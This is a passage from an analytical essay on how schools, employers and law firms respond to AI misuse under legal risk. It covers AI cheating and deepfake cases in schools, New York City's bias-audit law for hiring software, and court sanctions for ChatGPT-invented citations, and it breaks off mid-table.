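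Hingham rewrote its handbook for the 2024–25 school year to ban unauthorized AI explicitly. The new rule would defeat the argument the parents later made in court, and they had objected to part of the punishment by the spring of 2024. But many schools were updating their rules then anyway. Levenson gave the change almost no weight, partly because courts are reluctant to treat an improvement as an admission that the old rule was inadequate.

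Law firms quickly turned the rulings into advice for schools. After the Adelphi decision, LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* told private schools that appeals should go to someone who took no part in the original decision. Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case* offered schools five ways to avoid trouble, even though Hingham had won. Such advice may make schools more careful, but also more afraid than their legal risk justifies.

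Schools can avoid having to accuse students by changing how they assess them. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, is ending remote testing because of concerns about cheating, according to GradPilot. Supervised exams make misuse harder and avoid disputes about who wrote an essay.

Institutions may also do very little about cheating with AI. *Veel woorden, maar weinig daden op universiteiten bij bestrijden AI-fraude* (de Jongh, 2025), an article on a Dutch opinion site, reported in March 2025 that the 13 largest Dutch universities knew of no student caught that academic year using a chatbot improperly for a written assignment. Since many students use chatbots, that suggests under-enforcement, though some teachers may have dealt with cases informally. *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI* (LaChance, 2026), published on a conservative legal blog,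 reported that a Brown professor who alleged mass cheating with AI was more disappointed by the university's reaction than by the cheating.

### Fear, workload and doubt

The American suits suggest that schools face little risk of liability over AI cheating. Even if GradPilot had missed 49 suits for each one it found, there would be only 300, spread across thousands of colleges and high schools. The one student who clearly won received a clean record but no damages. Judges refused to let Rignol and the Michigan student sue anonymously, so a student who sues must attach their name to an accusation of cheating. Students can also win without suing. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F through an appeal in October 2026.

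The main burden of a lawsuit for a school is defending it, as it is for doctors, most of whom win when they are sued. Yale has spent more than a year and a half in court without a trial. Hingham argued that an injunction would discourage teachers from punishing students and encourage parents to sue over grades, and Judge Levenson agreed that the suit had already taken time and energy that the school needed for teaching. Hingham's argument is a plausible account of how fear of lawsuits might affect schools, but Hingham made it while trying to win its case.

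Fear of lawsuits is also hard to separate from workload, because lawsuits lead to hearings and hearings take time. If a hearing costs h, a university that cares only about these costs acts when p exceeds (L_a + h)/(L_a + L_v). In the earlier example, with L_a at 4 and L_v at 1, in thousands of dollars, the university needed to be 80 percent sure. If each hearing costs $500 in staff time, it needs to be 90 percent sure, and if each costs $1,000, it never acts. But a fair hearing also makes a suit less likely to succeed. If a $250 hearing reduces L_a from 4 to 1, the threshold falls to about 63 percent. Fair hearings can therefore make a university more willing to punish students if the hearings are cheap enough.

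These lawsuits and policy changes don't show how much fear of being sued influenced schools' responses. A teacher who suspects a student of using a chatbot but says nothing may fear a suit, lack time for the paperwork, or doubt the proof. A survey could ask teachers which reason applies, although doctors' answers to similar questions suggest that teachers might name the most respectable one. A better test would use the Adelphi ruling, which involved a private university and New York law. If fear of suits matters, private universities in New York should have changed their procedures or brought fewer cases after January 2026, compared with similar universities in neighboring states. Doubts about detectors and lack of time would have affected both groups equally.

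## Schools and sexual deepfakes of pupils

A sexual deepfake, unlike an essay written by a chatbot, can expose a school to lawsuits from both the pupil depicted and the pupil accused. The school also often has to act before anyone can show it the picture, as happened at a public middle school in Louisiana and a private school in Pennsylvania. At both, pupils reported the deepfakes, the school made a short inquiry that led nowhere, and a longer investigation later confirmed that the pictures existed.

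### Lafourche Parish, Louisiana

Around 7 a.m. on August 26, 2025, three girls at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux told their guidance counselor about rumors that boys were sharing AI-generated nude pictures of pupils (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025, *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, Associated Press). The girls had not seen the pictures, but they named a classmate and two pupils from other schools. No pupil admitted anything to the principal. A sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, because the boys had used Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after someone views them.

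More girls came forward during the day. One of the original three, aged 13, returned to the counselor in the afternoon and asked to call her father, but says she was not allowed to. The principal checked again at 2 p.m. and still found no pictures. "Kids lie a lot," the principal later told a disciplinary hearing. About 15 minutes after that check, the 13-year-old boarded the school bus and saw the boy she suspected showing the pictures to a friend. She slapped him, hit him again and, after two classmates joined in, punched and stomped on him. A video of the fight appeared on Facebook. The district sent her to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days.

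The sheriff's department made the opposite choice, charging two boys and not the girl. It charged the first boy on September 15 with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-made images, according to WBRZ's *Middle school student charged for allegedly sharing explicit photos of other students* (2025), and the second in December. Investigators eventually confirmed pictures of eight girls at the school and two adults. On November 5 the school board let the girl return on probation but kept the expulsion on her record, KPEL reported, citing her family.

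Nobody outside the district knows whether it disciplined the boys. The girl's lawyer has heard of no punishment, and the district says federal privacy law bars it from discussing individual pupils. The superintendent called the public account one-sided, and the district told CBS News that administrators began investigating immediately.

Differences in evidence could explain why the school punished the girl but seemed lenient toward the boys, even if it had no fear of lawsuits. In the formula used earlier, a school acts when p, the probability that the offense occurred, passes a threshold. The bus video put p for the fight close to 100 percent. On the afternoon of August 26, p for the pictures rested on rumors about messages that had vanished. A school that applied the same threshold to both could have punished the fight and not the pictures. This explanation is weaker for later weeks, since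 a boy faced criminal charges by the day of the girl's hearing.

### Lancaster Country Day School, Pennsylvania

In November 2023 a 14-year-old boy at Lancaster Country Day sent an altered nude picture of a schoolmate to a chat room, apparently by mistake. Prosecutors said he and another boy had been making such pictures and sharing them with each other, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). Someone sent a tip to Safe2Say Something, the state attorney general's anonymous tip line for school safety, and the tip reached the school.

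The two sides disagree about what the school did next. The families allege that staff interviewed the accused boy, accepted his denial, and neither questioned other pupils nor told parents, according to a summary of their court complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). The school says it investigated and reported its findings to the attorney general in December 2023. It also argues that the attorney general's office is a law enforcement agency and chose not to involve the local police, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). A spokesperson for that office told WHYY that it generally sends tips to the police or school staff for review and had done so in this case. The school and the state could each have thought the other was dealing with it.

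A mother contacted the police in May 2024. The families allege that the boys kept making pictures until at least that month. Detectives found 347 images and videos and identified 60 victims, 48 of them pupils at the school. Scolforo (2026) reported in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* that both boys admitted their part and that a judge gave them probation and 60 hours of community service in March 2026.

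The families sued the school in federal court on June 15, 2026, according to Varona (2026) in *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. In July the school asked the judge to dismiss the case, and on November 23 the families filed a revised complaint on behalf of 13 pupils and 18 parents. They claim negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and a breach of Title IX.

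No lawsuit over sexual deepfakes of pupils appears to have reached a judgment on a school's response. Two young women filed the newest one against a Utah school district in October 2026, over both real and fake nude photos. They allege that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026).

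### Why Title IX can reward not knowing

Title IX does not mention harassment or damages. Two five-to-four decisions by the US Supreme Court established when a harassed pupil can collect damages from a school.

In *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), a teacher had a sexual relationship with a pupil. The principal had heard complaints about the teacher's suggestive remarks in class but did not know about the relationship, and the Supreme Court denied damages. It reasoned that Title IX is a condition attached to federal money, so a school should pay only if an official with the power to correct the problem actually knew about it and responded with deliberate indifference. Proof that the school should have known is not enough. *Davis v. Monroe County* (1999) extended this rule to harassment by classmates. In that case, a mother had complained for months about a boy who groped her fifth-grade daughter,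 and the school did not discipline him.

After *Davis*, a pupil who sues over a classmate's deepfakes has to prove that:

1. the school receives federal money;
2. an official with authority to act actually knew of the harassment;
3. the school's response was clearly unreasonable, given what it knew;
4. the harassment was severe, pervasive and offensive enough to deny the pupil equal access to education;
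5. the school had substantial control over the harasser and the setting.

The first condition matters at Lancaster because Title IX does not bind a private school that takes no federal money. The families point to E-Rate, which subsidizes schools' internet connections, and a pandemic loan program for employers as federal funding. The third condition would be the harder one to meet in Lafourche, where staff had only about seven hours between the first complaint and the fight, and did investigate, however feebly. At Lancaster, about six months passed between the tip and the call to the police.

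Under the second condition, a school can lose fewer lawsuits by hearing about fewer cases. Suppose that deepfakes target ten pupils at a school, and that the school mishandles one in four of the cases it hears about badly enough to lose a lawsuit. If only two cases reach the principal, the school can expect to lose 0.5 lawsuits. If it trains every teacher to pass on rumors and eight cases reach the principal, it can expect to lose two, even though it now handles six cases properly instead of one or two. To bring its expected losses back to 0.5, it would have to cut its failure rate to one in sixteen. The firms Arlen describes face the same problem when they monitor their staff.

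But a school gains little from ignorance once somebody has complained. In *Doe v. Fairfax County School Board* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that a school has actual knowledge when it receives a report that a reasonable person would read as alleging harassment, whether or not officials believe it. That ruling does not bind courts in Louisiana or Pennsylvania, but under it the Lafourche principal's doubts would not mean that the school lacked actual knowledge. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest before anyone complains, when a school decides whether to train staff, ask pupils what images are circulating, or set up an easy way to report them.

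The Education Department's 2020 Title IX rule also narrows the gap. It treats a report to any employee of an elementary or secondary school as knowledge by the school, so telling a guidance counselor counts as telling the school. The school must then offer the pupil support, such as a different bus or timetable. A 2024 replacement would have required schools to do more, and the department said it covered AI-generated images. A federal judge in Kentucky struck it down in January 2025, and the department returned to the 2020 version.

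Enforcement of the rule is weak. The department can in principle cut off a school's funding, but it usually accepts a promise to improve. In March 2025 it announced layoffs that would close seven of the 12 regional offices of its civil rights branch. Private suits have also become weaker. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), which concerned other civil rights laws, many lower courts have refused to award damages for emotional distress under Title IX. Distress is the main injury a deepfake causes, so families have good reason to add negligence claims, as those at Lancaster did.

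### The duty to report

Laws on reporting child abuse push schools the other way. American states require teachers and other "mandated reporters" to tell the authorities when they suspect abuse, and in Pennsylvania a willful failure to report is a crime. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than actual knowledge, and the penalty falls on the employee personally. Reporting carries little legal risk because states protect people who report in good faith. A New Jersey parent brought more than twenty claims against a private school and its staff, alleging that they had reported him for child abuse in retaliation for his complaints about its technology. The state agency found the abuse allegations "Not Established", but a judge dismissed his suit, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore.

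Pennsylvania's duty to report child abuse turned out not to apply at Lancaster. Government Technology's *Parents to Sue Pennsylvania School District Over Deepfakes* reproduces a letter in which the parents' lawyer told the trustees that mandated reporters must report a claim whether or not they believe it. The district attorney, Heather Adams, disagreed and charged nobody at the school, and her office explained that "child-on-child harm is exempted" from the state's definition of abuse. Staff still had to report some acts by children, such as rape, indecent assault and indecent exposure, but the statute did not include making or sharing sexual images among them. Even specialists could overlook the gap. Mission Kids (2025), a child advocacy center, told state senators that an AI image using a real child's face clearly counted as reportable abuse, without addressing in that passage what happens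 when another child makes it.

The state has now closed the gap. As introduced, Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026) added the missing crimes to the list and created a separate duty to report suspected sexual abuse material, real or artificial, even if a minor made it. Governor Josh Shapiro signed the bill in late October 2026. It takes effect 90 days later, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026). Reports go to ChildLine, the state's abuse hotline, and the state must forward them to the police, the Altoona Mirror reported.

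The sponsors also cited a case in Bucks County, where two middle school pupils made deepfakes of 12 girls in 2025. Pennsylvania House Democrats said neither case was reported to law enforcement. But parents in the Council Rock district, in the same county, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that administrators did contact the police, after waiting five days.

A school can now face four different tests over the same picture:

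| Source of liability | What the school must have known | What counts as failure | Who pays, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title IX lawsuit | An official with authority actually knew | A clearly unreasonable response | The school, in damages |
| Federal Title IX rule | Any employee had notice | A clearly unreasonable response, or skipping required steps | The school, through an investigation and possible loss of funds |
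| Pennsylvania's new reporting law | A mandated reporter had reasonable cause to suspect | Not reporting immediately | The employee, through prosecution |
| Negligence lawsuit | The school knew or should have known | Carelessness | The school, in damages, though many states shield public schools |

Under the reporting law, administrators risk prosecution if they hesitate but almost nothing if they pass on every rumor. As with the banks in Takáts's model, this is likely to produce reports about people who did nothing wrong. A mistaken report does more harm to a pupil than to a bank customer, because police may seize a 14-year-old's phone and question the family. The law may also do little for discipline inside the school, because an administrator who has called the hotline can feel that someone else is handling the matter. That would match what Frakes and Gruber found in military hospitals,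 where fear of lawsuits encouraged easy, safe precautions more than risky action.

### Suits by the pupils whom schools punish

A public school that suspends a boy over a deepfake must give him an explanation and a chance to respond, as Hingham did for its pupil. It may also have to defend its right to punish something he did at home. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with a pupil whom a school had removed from the cheerleading squad over a vulgar Snapchat post she made off campus. But the Court left schools room to act against serious bullying and harassment of particular people, which would cover most deepfakes of classmates. Some schools still sound unsure of their authority. Facing complaints about Council Rock and Radnor, where 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that deepfakes targeted five girls, schools told the Inquirer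 that they have no role in criminal investigations and limited power over what pupils do off campus.

Before a school can discipline a pupil for sexual harassment under Title IX, the federal rule requires it to notify both sides in writing, let them see and answer the evidence, and offer an appeal. The school can remove a pupil at once only if he poses an immediate physical threat, and making or sharing a deepfake may not meet that test. A school that keeps an accused boy in class for several weeks may therefore be following the rule.

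Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in *Davis*, warned that schools would face lawsuits from every side, because the victim's demand for speed conflicts with the accused's demand for a fair hearing. The majority answered that a school may reasonably decline to impose a punishment that would expose it to legal claims. A school sued by a victim can thus argue in its defense that it reasonably feared a suit by the accused.

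This could push schools toward leniency, but in the Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Utah disputes every lawsuit, filed or threatened, has come from the girls' side. In Lafourche, the girl whom the school expelled was also a target of the pictures. "Sometimes in life we can be both victims and perpetrators," the superintendent told the school board. The girl's lawyers said in November 2025 that they would sue in federal court. Title IX forbids schools to retaliate against pupils who report harassment, but the district could answer that it punished her for the assault.

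### Why the schools were slow

Surveys suggest that schools punish pupils severely when they catch them sharing sexual deepfakes. In 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, surveyed high school pupils and middle and high school teachers across the United States for its report *In Deep Trouble*, with about a thousand or more people in each sample. About 15 percent of the pupils and 11 percent of the teachers knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the past school year. Among teachers who said their school had caught a pupil sharing such images, 71 percent reported that the pupil had been suspended for more than three days, expelled or referred to the police.

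The 71 percent figure is based on about 110 teachers, 11 percent of the thousand surveyed, so its margin of error is at least 8 points either way. Teachers are also more likely to hear about a case that ends in expulsion than one that ends in a quiet talk. Still, the figure does not suggest that schools are generally afraid to punish pupils. It is consistent with the Lafourche and Lancaster cases if schools' difficulty comes earlier, in finding out what happened.

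Stanford researchers Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu conducted 52 interviews with educators, police and others for *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) and found that most schools were not discussing "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into nudes, with their pupils. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but Lafourche fits this finding. Its AI guidance mainly concerned schoolwork, and its cyberbullying lessons dated from 2018. Lack of training explains the events of August 26 better than fear of lawsuits does, because a principal worried about being sued by the girls would hardly have let the accused boy ride home on their bus.

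Publicity probably affected what Lafourche did afterward. In a joint statement, the district and the sheriff's office described "overwhelming" outrage on social media over the fight video and demands to hold the pupils in the fight accountable, but they did not say that this led to the expulsion. Public attention later also helped the girl, and by March 2026 two bills on AI-made sexual images of children were moving through the Louisiana legislature (Curtis, 2026, *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*).

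At Lancaster, either embarrassment or fear of lawsuits could explain why the school handled the tip quietly in 2023. But a school that mainly feared lawsuits had every reason to call the abuse hotline, even if the law did not strictly require it, because a confidential call carried almost no legal risk and would have been its best protection against the families' claims. A school that mainly feared a scandal had reason not to call, because doing so could lead to a police investigation. The families allege that nobody called. That suggests the school's leaders were embarrassed or thought the matter closed, rather than afraid of liability, unless they feared a suit by the accused boy's parents more than suits by the girls' families.

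A year later, lawsuits clearly influenced the school's decisions, but so did other pressures. Most of the 225 pupils in the upper school walked out on a Friday in November 2024. The following Monday, the parents' lawyer gave the trustees 48 hours to accept the resignations of the head of school and the board president. Both were still in their posts when the deadline passed, and they resigned a day after the parents went to court.

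## New York City's law on hiring algorithms and the employers who published nothing

Employers in New York City may have a legal reason to say little about the software that screens their job applicants, much as a school can sometimes lower its legal risk by hearing about fewer deepfakes. Since July 2023 the city has required many employers to have this software tested for bias every year and to publish the results, which a rejected applicant could use in a lawsuit. Very few have published anything. The possible wrongdoer in these cases is the employer itself, not a member of staff who misuses AI.

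### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool for a job in the city must hire an independent auditor each year to compare how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. It must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool.

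Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using a tool that the audit shows to be biased, and it does not require the audit to examine age or disability. The fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Akin Gump's *New NYC Law on Preventing Bias in Automated Employment Assessments*. Candidates cannot sue under the law, but they can still sue under older discrimination laws.

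The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in April 2023. The software's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. Two companies using the same software can therefore have different duties if recruiters at one rely more heavily on its score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

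### How an auditor calculates bias

If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the software passes 80 of the men and 60 of the women on to a recruiter, the selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anybody intended it. The rule is only a rough guide, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination.

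Ratios for small groups are unreliable. The insurer The Hartford published an audit in which some groups had fewer than ten applicants and ratios as low as 0.33, according to Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*. If the software passes 2 of 8 people in one group and 40 percent of the group with the highest pass rate, the smaller group's ratio is about 0.63. Passing one more person in the smaller group would raise its ratio to about 0.94.

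For tools that score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. In an audit for NBCUniversal, which Groves (2024) reproduces in *Code & conduct*, 50 percent of Asian applicants and 45 percent of Hispanic applicants scored above the median, so the ratio of the Hispanic rate to the Asian rate was about 0.9.

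This measure can miss a larger gap among the people an employer interviews. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other are above the median. If the employer interviews only people who score as high as the top 5 percent of the first group, about 3.8 percent of the second group will qualify. The ratio falls from 0.9 to about 0.77, which is below four-fifths.

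Employers can also base their audits on pooled data. NBCUniversal's audit covered about 4 million applications to several employers, so it provides little information about how NBCUniversal itself used the tool.

### How few employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found audits posted by 18 of 391 employers and notices posted by 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

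Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for employers publishing nothing, because outsiders cannot tell whether such an employer is breaking the law. It may use no hiring algorithm, have decided that its software falls outside the law, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to.

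For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit they could find. An industry report estimated that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software, but such software does not always score candidates, and the law covers only some of the tools that do.

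For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Several auditors said they had completed audits for clients who then chose not to publish them, and some said clients were waiting to see whether the city would impose fines. An interviewee with experience at a software vendor said, "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". Wright and colleagues suggested that lawyers may have advised clients to withhold results, but this is an inference, and the published interviews do not quote an auditor who saw such advice.

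James Sherer, a partner at the law firm BakerHostetler, told Fleischer-Black that litigators or competitors could collect the published figures. But he also said he had not heard of many organizations being "truly worried" about the law's requirements.

### Why silence could be cheaper

An employer that is unlikely to be fined can save money by not publishing its audit. Suppose that 100 days without a posted audit would lead to about $150,000 in fines, and the employer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the city will act. The expected fine is $1,500. If publishing a low ratio would raise the chance of a discrimination suit by half a percentage point, and a suit would cost $1 million, the expected cost of publishing is $5,000. If the chance of a fine rose to 10 percent, the expected fine would be $15,000 and publishing would cost less.

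These figures are invented, but the small chance of a fine is realistic. The department relies on complaints, and applicants seldom complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who audits public bodies, released a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints. The department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed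 nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Publishing nothing therefore protected employers from the city as well as from claimants. This may change, because the department agreed to adopt most of DiNapoli's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring algorithms affect employees.

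A discrimination suit could cost an employer less than the fines, which could reach $547,500 for a full year of violations. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached the first American settlement over a biased hiring algorithm, for $365,000, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The company's software had rejected older applicants automatically, so the case did not depend on an impact ratio. But private suits on behalf of many applicants could cost far more.

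### Fear of claims or freedom to opt out?

The simpler explanation is that employers published nothing because the law let them decide that it did not apply to them. The best evidence is that Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients put their audits aside after the city issued its narrower definition in April 2023. The new definition changed whether these employers had to publish, but discrimination law had not changed that month, so publishing a disparity was no riskier than before.

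Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. But only a small minority of the employers replied, and a company hiding a bad audit would be unlikely to say so. One company said that it complied by using hiring algorithms only for jobs outside New York City, a form of avoidance similar to a surgeon refusing risky patients.

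Other evidence suggests that some employers feared legal claims. A company the law did not cover had no need to pay for an audit and then withhold it. White's clients show one innocent explanation, which is that an employer might have ordered the audit before the definition changed. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors described withheld audits of systems the law did cover. At least one employer also took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories and did not answer the researchers' questions, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

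The published ratios also look better than auditors expected. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 were below 0.8, although auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Employers with poor results may have chosen not to publish them. But the auditors' impressions are weak evidence, because the auditors may have been remembering a single low ratio in a long report.

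Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of published audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 9 of 386 ratios were that low, because their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, about half of such reports would include a low one. Many employers therefore published a figure that a claimant might use, which would be unexpected if fear of lawsuits alone determined what they published. The published audits do not show how many other employers withheld such a figure.

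Employers probably published nothing mainly because they could decide for themselves that the law did not cover them, and partly because they feared legal claims. The two reasons are hard to separate because an employer that fears a claim has a reason to decide that it is not covered. Wright and colleagues recommend basing coverage on what the software does, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the output. If New York did that and employers still published nothing, fear of claims or weak enforcement would be the more likely cause.

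In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. More employers should have published audits afterward if they had mainly feared the EEOC, but the order should have made little difference if they feared private suits. Repeating Gerchick and colleagues' search for 2025 and 2026 would show which happened, although stricter enforcement by the city would make the result harder to interpret.

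Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients did not record applicants' race or sex and concluded from this that they could not be biased. This fits Arlen's model of firms that avoid creating evidence against themselves, although one client's stated reason was that the data were sensitive. Race or sex was also missing for some applicants in 83 percent of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. If those applicants had all belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

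### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known suit of the kind employers fear is *Mobley v. Workday*, over screening software that many employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his 40s with a disability, sued in February 2023. He argues that Workday acted as an agent of the companies that turned him down and that its recommendations had a disparate impact, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

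Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a collective action in May 2025, a step that required him to meet only a "low bar," according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). People aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, had until March 7, 2026, to join, and the group could number in the millions, according to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026).

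Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, but neither covers California, where Mobley sued. In June, Judge Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had objected that the state's law did not cover its screening of people outside California for jobs outside California, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). By then, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

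Mobley's case gives employers more reason to fear claims than to withhold audits. He sued five months before New York began enforcing its law, so he did not need a published audit to start. His collective action concerns age, which the city's audits leave out. A published ratio could still help someone claiming race discrimination, since applicants rarely know how software treated anyone else. The suit was also at an early stage when most employers first decided whether to publish, so it cannot explain much of why employers published nothing in 2023.

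### Laws that count testing in an employer's favor

Local Law 144 gives an employer no legal protection for publishing its bias audit. Wright and colleagues noted that no federal body had offered a safe harbor for these audits either. Three states, by contrast, let companies use their own testing as part of a legal defense.

| State | How testing can help | Who can enforce the rule | Start date |
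|---|---|---|---|
| California | Testing for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, as is a lack of testing | Applicants, workers and the state | October 1, 2025 |
| Colorado (2024 law) | A company that assesses its system and follows other required steps is presumed to have taken reasonable care | The state attorney general | Postponed from February to June 30, 2026 |
| Texas | A company that finds a violation through its own testing has a defense if it also follows a recognized risk framework | The state attorney general | January 1, 2026 |

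California's rule most directly changes the calculation that New York employers face. A California court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. Finding a ratio of 0.7 gives an employer evidence in its favor if it fixes the problem and evidence against it if it does nothing. An employer that never tests may also have to explain why. Testing is therefore attractive mainly to employers that can fix what they find, and many cannot because they rent the software from a vendor that controls how it works.

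Colorado's 2024 law offered a stronger reward but also created a risk. A company that discovered its system had discriminated had to tell the attorney general within 90 days, so an employer might hesitate to look closely for discrimination, even though doing so would help establish reasonable care. Lawmakers postponed the law to revise it first, and by December 2026 even the original version could have influenced employers for only five months.

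The defense in Texas matters less for hiring software because the law prohibits only intentional discrimination. A disparate impact alone does not prove a violation, so a low ratio creates little legal risk under that law, though applicants can still rely on federal law. Illinois offers no such defense. Since January 1, 2026, it has required notices about AI and banned discriminatory uses of it in employment, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

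No study appears to have measured whether any of these rules has made employers test more. California would be the best place to look, because its rule has been in force longest and rejected applicants can sue there. Researchers could ask audit firms whether orders from California employers rose more after October 2025 than orders from similar employers in other states. Counting published audits would not work, because California does not require employers to publish them.

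## Law firms after courts punished invented citations

Law firms have to police AI misuse by their own staff, and judges have been punishing firms and their lawyers when they fail. The usual offense is an invented citation, a reference in a court filing to a decision that does not exist or does not say what the lawyer claims. A judge can fine a lawyer, remove the lawyer from the case or throw out the client's claim without a separate lawsuit. A firm is much more likely to suffer for missing a fake citation than for disciplining an innocent lawyer, so the earlier threshold formula predicts strict enforcement.

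### How a fake case gets past three lawyers

A chatbot writes a citation the way it writes anything else, by producing words that are likely to come next. Case names, page numbers and dates follow a regular pattern, so a fake citation looks like a real one. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes in unusual detail what happens after lawyers file fake citations.

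Three lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, were defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 William Cranford drafted two routine motions. Matthew Reeves, the partner supervising him, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting legal points he already believed, and added five citations without checking them. Cranford proofread the additions but did not look up the cases, because he did not normally check his superiors' citations. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, scanned one motion for its facts and headings, approved it within about 15 minutes and never read the other. The prisoner's lawyers looked up the cases and found that one reference number led to an unrelated dispute about an injury at sea.

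Adding reviewers does not help if each of them leaves the citations to someone else. In a Chicago case that went wrong in much the same way, Danielle Malaty, a partner at Goldberg Segalla, used ChatGPT to help draft a motion for the Chicago Housing Authority. According to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, she said she knew that other partners would review her work, while the lead lawyer said he did not consider checking cases part of his final review.

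Specialist legal software reduces the problem but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found that leading legal research tools gave invented or false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, though the versions tested are now a few generations old.

### Who was punished

*Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline, set the early pattern in June 2023. The claimant's lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions and, when challenged, submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, records that the judge made two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Most fines over the next two years ran from $500 to $5,000.

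In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco decided in *Johnson v. Dunn* that fines were not stopping lawyers from filing invented citations. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her ruling to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. Lunsford had not known that AI was used, but he had made no effort to verify the motions and had tried to skip the hearing. Manasco did not sanction their firm itself.

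| Ruling | Lawyers punished | Firm |
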